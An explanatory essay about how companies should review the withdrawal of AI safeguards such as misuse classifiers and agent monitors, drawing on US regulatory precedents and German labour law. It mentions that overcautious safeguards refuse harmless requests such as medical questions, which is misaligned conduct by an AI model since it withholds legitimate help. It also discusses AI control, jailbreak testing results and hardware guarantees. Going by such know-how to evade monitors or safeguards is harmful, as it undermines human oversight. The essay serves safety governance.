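The Court sent the question back to NHTSA rather than ordering it to require airbags. It said in a footnote that NHTSA had enough reason to suspend the requirement while it studied the matter, but not to revoke it. A regulator can therefore suspend a rule quickly when it has doubts, but needs a fuller explanation to revoke it.

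### Changes of government and changes of mind

All nine justices agreed about the airbags, but four of them, led by William Rehnquist, thought NHTSA had adequately explained its doubts about detachable belts. Rehnquist observed that the agency's new view seemed to be related to the election of a president from a different party. He wrote that a change of administration is "a perfectly reasonable basis" for a regulator to reassess costs and benefits, as long as it stays within the limits set by Congress.

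His argument relies on voters having chosen the new leaders. A new chief executive at an AI company may also care less about a risk than her predecessor did, but the people exposed to the risk did not choose her. A company that borrowed the Court's test would therefore have less reason to accept "the new leadership sees it differently" as an explanation.

The Court returned to the subject in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated isolated swear words on television, but in 2004 it began to treat them as indecent. By five votes to four, the Court rejected the broadcasters' argument that a regulator changing its policy must give stronger reasons than one adopting a policy for the first time. The regulator must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy, but it doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than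 the old one.

*Fox* clarifies that the car safety case requires more explanation for a revocation than for a refusal to act, but not more than for an adoption. The Court kept two exceptions, requiring a more detailed explanation if the new policy rests on facts that contradict the regulator's earlier findings, or if people have seriously relied on the old policy. NHTSA's revocation would probably have fallen under the first exception, because it contradicted the 1977 findings. In dissent, Stephen Breyer argued that a regulator should always have to explain why it changed its mind, not only why the new policy is reasonable.

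Under the majority's approach, the freight company's manager could write that he knows he is reversing a decision, that monitoring costs $20,000 a month and that he prefers to spend the money elsewhere. Breyer would also ask what had changed since the company decided that the monitor was worth its cost. Even the majority would want the manager to address the earlier evidence if he now claimed that the agents never make dangerous mistakes and the company had adopted the monitor because they did.

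US law applies the same procedure, as well as the same test, to adopting and withdrawing a rule. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that a federal agency must use the same procedure to repeal a rule as it used to issue it. If the agency had to publish a proposal and invite comments before adopting the rule, it must do so again before repealing it. But if it issued guidance without inviting comments, it can withdraw the guidance in the same way. This is the plainest form of a same-review rule, and its strength depends entirely on how demanding the adoption procedure was.

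Agencies can skip public comment for "good cause", such as urgency. In April 2025, President Donald Trump told them to use that exception, where they could, to repeal regulations they considered unlawful. If courts widely accept this use of the exception, repealing those regulations will become easier than adopting them.

### What the insurers won

After the Supreme Court's decision, NHTSA suspended the old requirement for a year and consulted the public again. In July 1984 the government issued a new rule that required passive restraints to be phased in from September 1986. Each car with an airbag counted as one and a half cars towards its manufacturer's quota.

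The government would also drop the new rule's requirement if states with two-thirds of the US population passed suitable laws on wearing seat belts by 1 April 1989. The insurers called this a "trap door" and sued again. In *State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co. v. Dole* (1986), the D.C. Circuit held that the challenge had come too early because the condition might never be met. The condition was never met, and in 1991 Congress required airbags by statute.

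The trap door specified in advance what evidence would justify withdrawal, so nobody would have to argue later about whether circumstances had changed. It also gave manufacturers who disliked airbags a reason to campaign for seat belt laws, which save lives too. The risk was that a state's population would count towards the two-thirds even if few drivers there obeyed its seat belt law.

Courts reviewed the withdrawal by the same standard as an adoption, but drivers still waited years for protection. NHTSA revoked the requirement before it was due to begin in September 1982, and its replacement began four years after that date. An AI company might release several generations of models in that time. The review also depended on someone outside the government with the money and motive to sue, in this case insurers, who pay for crash injuries. Few outsiders lose money directly when an AI company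 drops a monitor, and most would never hear of it.

Also, a court could check NHTSA's reasoning only because the agency had published it, in 1977 and again in 1981. The freight company has no equivalent record unless the four parties who approved the monitor wrote down what they expected it to achieve.

### The test for nuclear emergency plans

Each US nuclear power plant has an emergency plan for judging how serious an accident is, alerting the authorities and advising people nearby to shelter or leave. Under 10 CFR 50.54(q), a plant must get approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses it, before making a change that reduces the plan's effectiveness. It may make other changes on its own.

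The plant does the screening itself, in roughly these steps:

1. It decides whether it is changing the plan. Additions, modifications and removals all count.
2. It checks whether the changed plan would still meet the NRC's requirements, which include 16 planning standards. If not, the plant needs an exemption from the requirement.
3. It asks whether the change would reduce its capability to carry out an emergency function. If so, it must apply to amend its licence and wait for the answer.
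4. If the change passes, the plant can put it into effect. It must keep its analysis and send the NRC a report with a summary within 30 days.

Suppose a plan provides four teams to measure radiation downwind, and three would be enough to meet the requirements. Cutting one team passes the second step but probably fails the third, because the plant could then take fewer measurements in an emergency. If faster equipment lets three teams cover the same ground in the same time, the plant keeps its capability and can make the cut. The test therefore lets the plant change its methods as long as the plan can still achieve as much.

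The third step protects the margin above the legal minimum. Without it, a plant could lawfully trim a generous plan little by little until it only just complied. Such gradual weakening would be hard to catch under OpenAI's framework because it doesn't specify a baseline. Under the nuclear rule, the baseline is the current plan, and the plant has to compare each change with it. Even so, a series of cuts that each looked harmless could pass if nobody considered their combined effect.

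The argument for reviewing reductions more strictly is that the plant saves money when it cuts a team, while people living downwind bear most of the added risk. They can't check for themselves how the plan works, so the NRC does it for them. An improvement creates no such conflict, and requiring permission would only delay it.

Self-screening is a weak point because a plant that wants to avoid a licence amendment has a motive to conclude that nothing important has changed. The NRC can catch a mistake afterwards from the 30-day report, and its inspectors can look at the retained analysis. A plant that deliberately hid a change would be harder to catch, but it would be breaking the terms of its licence.

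The NRC is more tolerant of small changes to the plant itself. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a plant can alter equipment or procedures without a licence amendment if, among other conditions, the change causes no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident. The test for emergency plans has no such exception for small reductions. A regulator can therefore choose how much weakening triggers a review, and the NRC has made different choices for different safeguards.

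### Proposals to relax the nuclear test

The NRC's staff have considered dropping the third step. NRC's *Transformative Change to 10 CFR 50.54(q)* proposed letting a plant make any change that left its plan in compliance, even if the change made the plan less effective. The staff reasoned that the plant is responsible for compliance and "owns and manages 'the margin' above" it.

There is a good argument for this. If plant managers who volunteer a fourth team need a licence amendment to drop it, they have a reason not to volunteer one. They may prefer to write a plan that only just meets the standards and leave any extra capability out of it. AI developers would have the same incentive.

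Under the staff's proposal, a plant would have reported each change within 30 days of making it. The NRC would then have had 180 days to object, after which the change would have counted as accepted. A plant could have run a weaker plan for up to 210 days before the NRC's deadline to object. The staff wanted plants to keep records of changes for as long as they held a licence, so that inspectors could check them later. Such records help to assign blame, but they can't replace a team that is missing during an accident.

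In July 2026 the NRC formally proposed a narrower version in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. A plant would have to check whether a change reduced the plan's effectiveness only if the change involved a "risk-significant" part of the plan. Those parts are classifying an emergency, notifying people, assessing the accident and taking protective action, along with the staff and facilities required for them. For other changes, the plant would only have to show that it still met the requirements.

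The four measuring teams would probably stay under the stricter test, since they help to assess the accident. A plant that wanted to send local residents its safety leaflet less often would probably not face that test. This is a sensible way to save reviewers' time, provided that the list is right. Leaflets can look unimportant, but residents need to know the route in an evacuation.

The same proposal would remove another check. Currently, people with no direct responsibility for running a plant's emergency programme review all parts of it. The NRC considers this redundant because its own inspection programme has improved, and would keep only an annual review of how the plant works with outside authorities. If the NRC adopts both changes, fewer reductions will need approval, and fewer independent people will be looking for reductions that were made without the approval they needed.

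The proposal follows Executive Order 14300, in which President Trump directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations. The NRC presented the proposal as a way to remove "unnecessary conservatism" and build reactors faster. It estimated that the whole package, most of which is unrelated to emergency plans, would save the industry and the agency $1.86 billion.

The existing test still appeared to be in force in late October 2026. In *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, Hale (2026) described a different measure, on the use of government test data, as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the order. More revisions may follow, as Hale (2026) reported in September in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* that the NRC wants to eliminate outdated requirements for existing plants as well as new ones.

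### The backfit rule

A different nuclear rule, the backfit rule (10 CFR 50.109), limits the changes the regulator can impose on plants. The NRC can generally require a plant to change its equipment or procedures only if it shows that the change would substantially increase public safety or security and that the increase would justify the cost.

The NRC need not weigh costs when a change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, or to make a plant comply with existing requirements. The first exception exists partly because the federal appeals court in Washington struck down an earlier version of the rule in 1987. That version would have let the NRC consider costs even when deciding what adequate protection required. The NRC issued a corrected version the next year, and the court upheld it.

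The NRC's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 shows the exception's purpose. The agency ordered reactor operators to change their emergency programmes to ensure continued adequate protection. A later rule, which describes those orders, made wider changes to emergency planning and came with a backfit analysis (NRC 2011).

Together, the two rules require whoever wants to change the existing level of protection to justify the change, whether that is the regulator asking for more or the plant offering less. Owners can borrow billions of dollars to build a reactor because they know roughly what the NRC will require, and neighbours know that the plant won't quietly cut its emergency staff. The arrangement works well if the original level was about right, but if it was too low, the backfit rule makes it harder to raise.

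The 2026 changes would restrict plants less and the NRC more. The executive order calls for "stringent thresholds" on when the NRC can demand design changes after construction has begun, and the July proposal would set such thresholds for plants that use certain pre-approved designs. The NRC doesn't list the general backfit rule among the major provisions it would amend.

AI has neither half of this arrangement. No US regulator approves an AI developer's safeguards at the start, so there is no approved baseline for measuring a reduction. The NRC also has inspectors at the plants and standards for what a plan must achieve. A test for reduced effectiveness needs something similar, because "less effective" means little until someone has decided what the safeguard is for and how to measure its effectiveness.

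AI safeguards also change more often. A nuclear plant might revise its emergency plan a few times a year, while engineers may adjust a misuse classifier every week. The engineers would need a test they could run in minutes for most changes, and would keep the full review for the rest.

### Appliance standards that can only get stricter

US law on appliance energy use goes further and forbids weakening a standard. Under the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, the Energy Department sets minimum efficiency standards for products such as refrigerators and air conditioners. Under what lawyers call the anti-backsliding provision, the Department may not amend a standard to increase the energy a product is allowed to use or lower the efficiency required.

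Congress added it in 1987, after years of conflict. In the early 1980s the department had decided that most appliances needed no standard, and a federal court overturned that decision in 1985. Congress then wrote the first standards into the statute and allowed the department only to tighten them. Manufacturers supported the law because they preferred one predictable national standard to a different one in each state. They could invest in an efficient production line without worrying that a later government would let competitors sell cheaper, less efficient models.

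The main test of the provision concerned central air conditioners. In January 2001, just before Bill Clinton left office, the department published a standard that raised the minimum efficiency rating from 10 to 13. George W. Bush's administration postponed it and then replaced it with a standard of 12. The department argued that it could still reconsider because the stricter standard had not taken effect. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), a federal appeals court held that the ban on weakening applied as soon as the department published the standard. The standard of 12 was therefore unlawful because it was below 13, even though it was above the old minimum.

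Under a rule like this, opponents will concentrate on stopping a standard just before it is published, because they can't weaken it afterward. In December 2016, for example, the department finished work on four more standards, including one for portable air conditioners, and posted them briefly so that the public could point out errors. The next administration didn't publish them, and an appeals court ordered it to do so in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Perry* (2019).

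Officials have also tried to get around the provision without changing the numerical limit. Federal law limits a showerhead to 2.5 gallons of water a minute. In 2020 the department redefined "showerhead" so that each nozzle in a fixture counted separately, which let a fixture with three nozzles use 7.5 gallons a minute. The department argued that it had changed a definition, not a standard. It reversed the change in 2021, and in 2025 President Trump ordered that reversal undone. An AI company bound by a no-weakening rule could similarly weaken its safeguards by redefining which requests count as dangerous.

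The department did something similar with dishwashers. In 2020 it created a class for machines that finish a normal cycle within an hour, and set no efficiency standard for that class. It withdrew the class in 2022, partly because it believed the class had breached the ban on weakening. In *Louisiana v. Department of Energy* (2024), an appeals court found the withdrawal arbitrary. The court reasoned that even if the class was unlawful, the department should have considered other remedies, such as setting a suitable standard for fast machines. NHTSA made the same mistake when it failed to consider airbags.

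### Locking in mistakes

Critics of the anti-backsliding provision object that the department can't correct a standard that turns out to be too strict. In 2007, *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products, complained that some new washing machines left clothes nearly as dirty as they were before washing, and blamed a recent federal standard. Manufacturers later improved their designs. If they had not, the department could have refused to tighten the standard further, but only Congress could have relaxed it.

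The statute is meant to prevent such mistakes before a standard is adopted. The department may adopt a standard only if it is technically feasible and economically justified, and not if it would probably remove useful features from the market. The department must therefore predict how a product will perform under a standard that manufacturers won't have to meet for several years, and it can't lower the standard because of what it learns afterwards.

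Pressure to let the department revoke standards has grown. In May 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have allowed this, but it did not become law. A year later the department proposed to rescind or relax many energy and water rules, and environmental groups replied that the provision forbids much of the proposal.

A ban on weakening suits air conditioners better than AI safeguards because an official test measures an air conditioner's efficiency as a single number. Congress also requires the department to adjust the standard if a new test procedure would give the same machine a different score, so the department can't weaken the standard by making the test easier. No official test exists for a misuse classifier, and a single score would hide the trade-off between the attacks the classifier stops and the harmless requests it refuses.

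Nobody is trying to defeat an air conditioner, either, so a model that passed the test in 2006 would get about the same result today. But a classifier that stopped 98% of attacks in January might stop only 80% in June, because attackers have found ways around it. If the law only forbade the company to weaken the classifier, the company could comply by leaving it unchanged while its users became less safe.

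### Why German works councils can block monitoring but not demand it

Section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils a veto over the "introduction and use" of monitoring devices. The word "use" means the veto still applies after a device is introduced. If the freight company's monitor recorded only what the AI agents did, and the company later wanted to log which employee had instructed them, it would need the council's agreement again.

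If an employer installs a device without the council's agreement, the council can ask a labour court to order the employer to stop using it. Urgency is generally no excuse. A company that discovered on Friday that its AI agents were leaking customer files would still need to consult its council before logging staff activity on Saturday, unless the situation was a true emergency. Many companies avoid this problem by negotiating a general agreement in advance on how they will introduce new software.

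In 1989, the Federal Labour Court held that a council cannot demand monitoring (1 ABR 97/88). Lawyers generally read the decision to mean that an employer may also remove a monitoring device without the council's agreement, since doing so ends the intrusion.

The asymmetry is deliberate, because employees depend on the employer for their income and can't easily refuse to be watched. If the council could also demand monitoring, a majority might use a right created to protect employees' privacy to impose monitoring on colleagues who objected.

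The regional court in Hamm that departed from this view in 2021 had a reasonable argument too. Section 87 gives councils an equal say over a list of subjects, and on most of them either side can propose a change. The wording does not single out monitoring devices. Employees can also want a device for their own protection, since electronic time recording can prove unpaid overtime.

The Federal Labour Court reversed the Hamm decision on a narrower ground, so the 1989 ruling stood without the court having to defend it again. Councils have since gained some say in how working hours are recorded. In 2023, a regional court in Munich held that a council can press for rules on how the employer records hours, because the law already requires the employer to record them. A council can thus help shape a monitoring system that a statute requires, but it can't demand one on its own initiative.

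If a statute ever required German employers to monitor their AI agents, councils could not negotiate over whether to monitor, but they could negotiate over what the logs contained, who could read them and how soon the company deleted them.

For now, the works council's veto is a poor model for deciding whether an AI safeguard should exist, because the people the safeguard protects have no part in the decision. The council represents employees. If it and the employer can't agree, the arbitration board must fairly consider the interests of the business and of the employees concerned. Customers whose files an AI agent might leak have no representative of their own, so they depend on the employer to argue on their behalf.

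## Whether withdrawal should face the same review as adoption

"The same review" can mean that the same people must agree, or that someone must show the same thing to the same standard. A company could write either into a rule, and the two rules can lead to opposite results.

The freight company's product, legal and privacy teams and its largest customer might agree in an afternoon to remove the monitor and save $20,000 a month. But a rule about evidence would block the manager's proposal if the log showed that the agents still try to pay an unknown account every few weeks.

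The same four parties can also block a withdrawal that the evidence supports. Suppose engineers rebuild the agents so that they can no longer pay refunds or send files outside the company. Tests confirm this, so the monitor has nothing left to catch. But the largest customer is renegotiating its contract and withholds consent to get a better price, so the company keeps paying for the monitor.

A rule about evidence also has to cover cases where the evidence is unclear. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out the need for them. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company reserved the right to turn them off if it determined that a model did not cross the threshold. Doubt was therefore enough to adopt the protections but is not enough to withdraw them. This asymmetry comes from applying the same test to both decisions, which is whether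 the company can show that the model is safe enough without the protections.

### When a release relied on the safeguard

The best argument for equal review starts from the reasons a company had for releasing its model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out such reasons for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A red team, paid to get past the safeguards, measures how long it takes to extract harmful answers. The developer then estimates how many attackers would put in that much time, and from this how much risk the assistant adds. The conclusion that the risk stays below a chosen threshold also depends on the safeguards remaining in place or improving for as long as the assistant is available.

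If the developer removes a major safeguard, that claim becomes false and the conclusion no longer follows. The assistant may still be safe, but nobody has shown that it is. If the developer needed a good argument to release the assistant, it should need an equally good one to keep offering it without the safeguard.

The evidence for that further claim is thin. Clymer and colleagues cite the developer's own procedures and add that nobody outside the company seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards, but this doesn't rule out removal by people inside it. The procedures commit the developer to keep testing and to correct a dangerous situation within a month, but they don't specify who may switch off a classifier.

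Other safety cases limit what a company may change without fresh evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which an AI agent may merge its code into a company's products. The safety claim lasts three months and covers one model version, one set of surrounding software and one set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can propose code but not merge it until the company repeats the tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) similarly recommends stating in advance the conditions under which a safety case stops holding. The loss of a major safeguard would be a natural condition to list.

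However, this argument supports giving a withdrawal the same review as the *release*, which may differ from the review for adoption. At the freight company, only a release board would have considered whether the agents were safe to start work, and the company has to reconsider that question when it withdraws the monitor. The argument also doesn't cover a safeguard that no release relied on, such as an extra check that an engineer added.

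### Pressure to withdraw

The case for reviewing withdrawals more strictly rests on reasoning about incentives, because nobody has measured how often companies wrongly withdraw safeguards. A company that withdraws a safeguard saves money while other people bear most of the risk, as happens when a nuclear plant trims its emergency plan.

Competition adds to the pressure. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic argued it might fall behind if it alone kept some of its old commitments. Any company with a careless rival could make the same argument about an expensive safeguard.

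Stricter review can correct for this pressure. Suppose a monitor that costs $240,000 a year prevents a kind of theft that would cost $10 million. The monitor is worth having if the yearly chance of such a theft without it is above 2.4%. But if managers under pressure tend to estimate half the true chance, they will drop the monitor whenever the true chance is below 4.8%. The company could offset this by letting them drop it only when their estimate is below 1.2%. The strictness of the review should match the size of the bias, and a company that doesn't know that size could easily overcorrect.

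Outsiders are also less likely to notice a loss of protection than a gain. Zhu checked whether readers could learn what had happened to each commitment from the company's own account of a revision. They could not do so for 70% of the changes that weakened or removed a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Zhu does not infer that companies hide the changes on purpose. The figures concern written commitments, but if companies also disclose less about withdrawing working safeguards than about adopting them, withdrawals need more internal scrutiny to make up for the weaker scrutiny from outside.

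Some harm also outlasts the mistake that caused it. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) imagine a company that raises the number of requests customers may send each hour, after a long period of safe use and in response to feedback. The old limit had been stopping AI agents a few minutes into every hour. Now the agents become practical, and people use them to destabilise a small country's government and steal trade secrets about computer chips. The company quickly restores the limit, but the thieves still have the secrets.

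The scenario is fictional, but the decision in it is realistic. Nobody at the company would have thought of raising a usage limit as withdrawing a safeguard.

A strict rule protects poor safeguards as firmly as good ones. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, warns that when staff find a measure unreasonable, they may satisfy its letter and ignore its purpose. Compliance can also take up the time of the people who care most about safety. He considers Anthropic's work on resisting jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) a partial success, but is unsure whether it was worth all the effort. A rule that made such work nearly permanent would be hard to justify on that evidence.

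### Safeguards that misfire

People who favour lighter review of withdrawals can point to the harm that safeguards do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that systems tuned to catch more bad requests often refuse harmless ones and slow the service down. Models trained to be cautious may decline ordinary medical questions. Full logs help investigators find patterns that live monitoring missed, but many users don't want a company to keep their conversations. If a safeguard is doing this kind of harm, a longer review before withdrawal prolongs it.

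Making safeguards hard to withdraw may also discourage people from adopting them. The most direct testimony comes from Karnofsky, who always regarded Anthropic's first safety policy as a draft to improve on. He says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" one if he had expected people to treat any loosening as dishonourable. He didn't face that choice, and it concerns a written policy rather than a classifier. Still, he helped to design such policies, and other designers may reason the same way.

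Anthropic's early use of its ASL-3 protections fits this argument. The company adopted them partly to gain practice and kept the option to withdraw them, but only on the basis of a finding about the model. Clear conditions for withdrawal may encourage adoption as much as easy withdrawal does, and they can still require strong evidence.

Karnofsky would also like "some friction" when Anthropic revises its policy, though less than he faced in the year he spent on version 3.0.

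The argument from misfiring safeguards is about speed. A manager facing a flood of false alarms needs to turn the monitor off today, but doesn't need the power to leave it off for good. A company that treats suspension and permanent withdrawal as separate decisions can require a light review for suspension and a demanding one for withdrawal. Privacy is the harder case, because a monitor may cause harm even when it works as intended. The people recorded in its logs then have a claim to a permanent end to the monitoring, and a review that considered only the risk from the agents would ignore them.

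### From a request to a decision

A company that wanted to withdraw safeguards both quickly and carefully could combine several mechanisms, described here in roughly the order a manager would encounter them.

The first is a screening question about whether the change would reduce protection. Someone other than the person requesting the change should answer it by comparing the proposed safeguards with a record of those running when the company approved the release. Operators of US nuclear plants ask a similar question about changes to their emergency plans.

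For a classifier, the record could be a test result. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four answered all eight, and each needed at least an estimated 33 hours. If similar testers beat a new version in ten hours, it is weaker. The company has to test the version it will run, though. Anthropic cautions that its production classifiers, which were smaller than those in the challenge and designed to raise fewer false alarms, might be easier to beat.

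A log needs a different test. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends that any change to logging lead to new tests of how much evidence the log still captures. The paper, which concerns AI systems that improve themselves, also recommends letting such a system propose a safeguard but not be its only approver. Final approval should rest with something the system cannot modify. This matters for withdrawal too, because AI agents now write much of the software that monitors AI agents.

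If the answer to the screening question is no, the change goes ahead and the company records it. If the answer is yes, the next step depends on how bad the harm could be. The freight company might let a team leader relax a check on misspelt addresses, require a second approver to relax a check on small refunds, and send any change to a safeguard on customer files to the release board. A manager may describe a serious risk as a small one, so the company should assign each safeguard to a tier when adopting it, before anyone wants to remove it.

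Temporary suspension lets the manager switch the safeguard off at once, but software switches it back on after a fixed time unless an authorized person extends the pause.

The right length for a pause depends on how fast harm can happen. Clymer and colleagues simulated an AI assistant whose safeguards suddenly stopped working. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because an attacker would need a long time to make use of the assistant. A developer who responded within a month would be quick enough, but they note that a month would be far too long if someone could cause large-scale harm within days. Developers could use the same simulation to limit how long a deliberate suspension lasts. At the freight company, an agent can pay a fraudulent refund in seconds, so even a short pause in monitoring is unsafe by itself, and the company should also suspend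 the agents' power to pay refunds while the monitor is off. It should also cap the monitor's total time off in any month, or the manager could start a new pause whenever the old one ended.

A second approver makes a longer pause harder to abuse. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security controls for AI developers, includes dual authorization, under which a command runs only if two authorized people approve it. It suggests enforcing this technically, for example by splitting a cryptographic key between them. It also suggests rotating the duty so that two people don't get used to approving each other's requests, and considering the danger of waiting for a second person in an emergency. For withdrawals, the second person should not report to the first, because a second signature from the same team adds little when that team is behind on its deadline.

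Notice to a board or regulator is useful if it arrives before a permanent withdrawal and the recipient can refuse the withdrawal. For a suspension, notice soon afterwards is enough.

Publishing the reasons for withdrawing a safeguard lets outsiders judge the decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that without a record of changes and reasons, outsiders struggle to tell whether a company is adapting its commitments or weakening them. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and mark each one as a strengthening or a weakening. The timing of disclosure matters when a safeguard is in use, because announcing that a classifier is off tells attackers when to strike. A company could inform a regulator first and the public once a replacement is running.

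The last device is an expiry date, and its effect depends on what expires. A safeguard that expires can end without a vote, as the EU's exception for scanning messages did. If the permission to operate without the safeguard expires instead, the safeguard applies again until that permission is renewed.

### A restrictive default built into chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, take the second kind of expiry furthest. They discuss a proposed technology in which each advanced AI chip sits with a small processor that checks what the chip is doing and can refuse to let it continue. Countries that distrust each other could use it to enforce shared rules on AI, including a rule that certain models may run only with particular safeguards. Their basic design works as follows:

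1. A few major states or groups of states act as approvers. All of them must sign a change to the rules, so each has a veto.
2. Every set of rules has a limited life, such as three months, which a clock on the device tracks.
3. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the old ones.
4. If nobody renews or extends the rules, the device locks. In a more advanced version, it falls back to a baseline that allows only small computations or ones already known to be safe.

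Under this design, no single state can remove a safeguard, and a failure to agree never leaves the chips unrestricted. Expiry is also harder to evade than an order to stop, because a chip's owner can't forge a renewal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that the owner could, however, block a signal to shut down, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip.

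The vetoes still have a drawback, because every approver must accept a new restriction, so the one most willing to take risks determines how strict the rules can become. This symmetric veto makes safeguards hard to remove and equally hard to add.

Extensions cause a different problem. If every approver had to sign an extension, any one of them could demand concessions by threatening to shut down everyone's chips. If one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest a majority as one compromise, but with only three approvers, two could still act together against the third. They also consider accepting the threat of a shutdown, on the grounds that AI development affects everyone and should perhaps continue only with the consent of all the major parties.

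The length of each approval also matters. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that an operator with a three-month licence could ignore a new rule for three months, while very frequent renewals would burden operators. The baseline is hard to correct later, so a loophole in it could last as long as the chip.

Aarne and Petrie even describe a ratchet that is the reverse of the one in US appliance law, with rules that can only become more permissive. This could make sense after a serious accident, if governments began by banning almost all large computations and then allowed the ones that proved safe. But nobody could tighten the rules again if a permitted use turned out to be dangerous.

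The freight company could use the same idea without any of this hardware. It could give its agents permission to pay refunds for three months at a time, on condition that someone confirms the monitor is working. If nobody does, the agents can still prepare refunds, but a member of staff has to issue them. The company keeps running, though somewhat more slowly, and the inconvenience gives the operations team a reason to get the monitor confirmed.

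### The freight company's monitor under each rule

The next table applies four rules to three situations, using invented times. Adoption takes five months, as it did the first time. The release board needs three weeks to test the agents without a monitor, and the company's directors meet every three months. None of the rules yet includes a temporary suspension.

| Rule for withdrawal | Who decides | The monitor is costly | The monitor is faulty | A better one is available |
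|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter | The manager; a colleague confirms within three days | Same day; may lose a useful monitor | Minutes; may never switch it back on | Same day; may install a worse one |
| Equal, same people | Product, legal, privacy and the customer | An afternoon; may lose a useful monitor | A day or two; may then wait months to readopt it | Five months; may keep the older one too long |
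| Equal, same evidence | The release board | Three weeks; either error is possible | Three weeks; keeps a faulty monitor meanwhile | Two weeks of running both; either error is possible |
| Stricter | The release board, then the directors | Up to three months; may overpay | Up to three months; keeps a faulty monitor meanwhile | Up to three months; may keep the older one too long |

When the monitor's only drawback is its cost, three months of review costs the company $60,000, which is little compared with a $10 million theft. The same-people rule does badly here because it is as quick as the lighter rule and no better at detecting danger. The board's three-week test is the most useful step because it produces information that none of the four parties has.

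The calculation changes if the monitor is faulty. Suppose it wrongly stops 400 shipments a day, and each delay costs the company $50. The company loses $20,000 a day, which comes to $420,000 during the board's three-week test, or $1.8 million if it has to wait 90 days for the directors. No sensible company would accept that, and staff would probably find an unofficial way to turn the monitor off.

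An automatic suspension removes most of the difference between the rules. The manager switches the monitor off within minutes, and for the next 48 hours staff approve the agents' refunds and outgoing files by hand. If engineers fix the fault, the monitor is switched back on without a new adoption decision. If they don't, the security chief can extend the pause, but the agents still can't issue refunds or send files without approval. The more likely error is now a few days of slow service, which the company can tolerate.

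Replacing a monitor with a better one should be the easy case, but the company still needs to check that the new one is better. It could run both monitors on the same traffic and plant 200 forbidden actions in it, including 50 attempts to leak customer files.

| | Old monitor | New monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked files caught, out of 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Other forbidden actions caught, out of 150 | 110 | 150 |
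| Total caught, out of 200 | 150 | 170 |

The new monitor catches more in total than the old one, but only half as many leaks. Under the lighter rule, the manager would probably see the total and make the switch. A no-weakening rule would allow the switch if the company applied it to the total, but forbid it if the company applied it to each danger separately. The release board could approve the new monitor on condition that the old one keeps checking outgoing files.

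The order of the two steps matters too. If the company removes the old monitor first and the four parties then take five months to review the new one, neither monitor is in place during that time, and the upgrade is effectively a withdrawal. The simplest way to prevent this is to keep the old monitor running until the new one has passed its tests.

### Exemptions and lapses

A rule about withdrawing safeguards can miss exemptions, because an exemption leaves the safeguard on for everyone else. Anthropic lists the abuse of its exemptions for vetted customers among the ways an attacker might get help with a weapon, though it considers this unlikely. Vetting a customer doesn't help much if someone else is using its stolen access key, and Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch for stolen keys, particularly those of exempt organisations.

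Anthropic still monitors users it exempts from the classifiers and can turn the classifiers back on for them, so an exemption is easier to reverse than a general withdrawal. This is a good reason to give a single exemption a lighter review, but a weaker one if the user is also exempt from monitoring. That could happen with customers who handle classified information, for whom the Frontier Model Forum suggests detailed monitoring might be inappropriate.

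The larger problem is that an approver who considers one customer at a time may never notice that half the traffic is exempt. A company could set a ceiling on exemptions, such as 5% of requests, and treat anything above it as a withdrawal that needs the full review. Each exemption could also end after a year unless the customer applies again.

Lapses need a different remedy because nobody asks permission for them. Some monitors use probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a probe generally needs retraining for each new version of the model, although this is often quick. If a company forgets to retrain its probes, its monitor may still produce scores but no longer detect much.

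The company could catch lapses at each new release by taking the list of safeguards from the previous release and requiring staff to mark each one as retested on the new model or withdrawn. A blank entry would stop the release. Dropping a safeguard would then require an explicit decision, which somebody could review.

A renewal date can serve the same purpose between releases if it leaves time to react. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that countries bound by temporary commitments should promise to renew them some time before they expire. The others would then have warning if one intended to let its commitment lapse. The freight company could likewise require the monitor's quarterly confirmation a month early.

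### When a withdrawal looks like an update

Any rule on withdrawing safeguards gives people a reason to describe a withdrawal as something else. If removing a classifier needs the board's approval and updating one doesn't, a manager will prefer to call the change an update. The manager may even believe it, since most changes that weaken a safeguard also improve it in some way.

For example, Google DeepMind's safety framework once defined a danger level for AI research as a model that substantially accelerated progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. A later version refers only to "historical rates". Zhu points out that the company announced it had "sharpened" its danger levels, although this one had lost its only number. Zhu also found nine cases in which companies replaced a published framework with an altered text under the same version label, two of which involved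 material changes.

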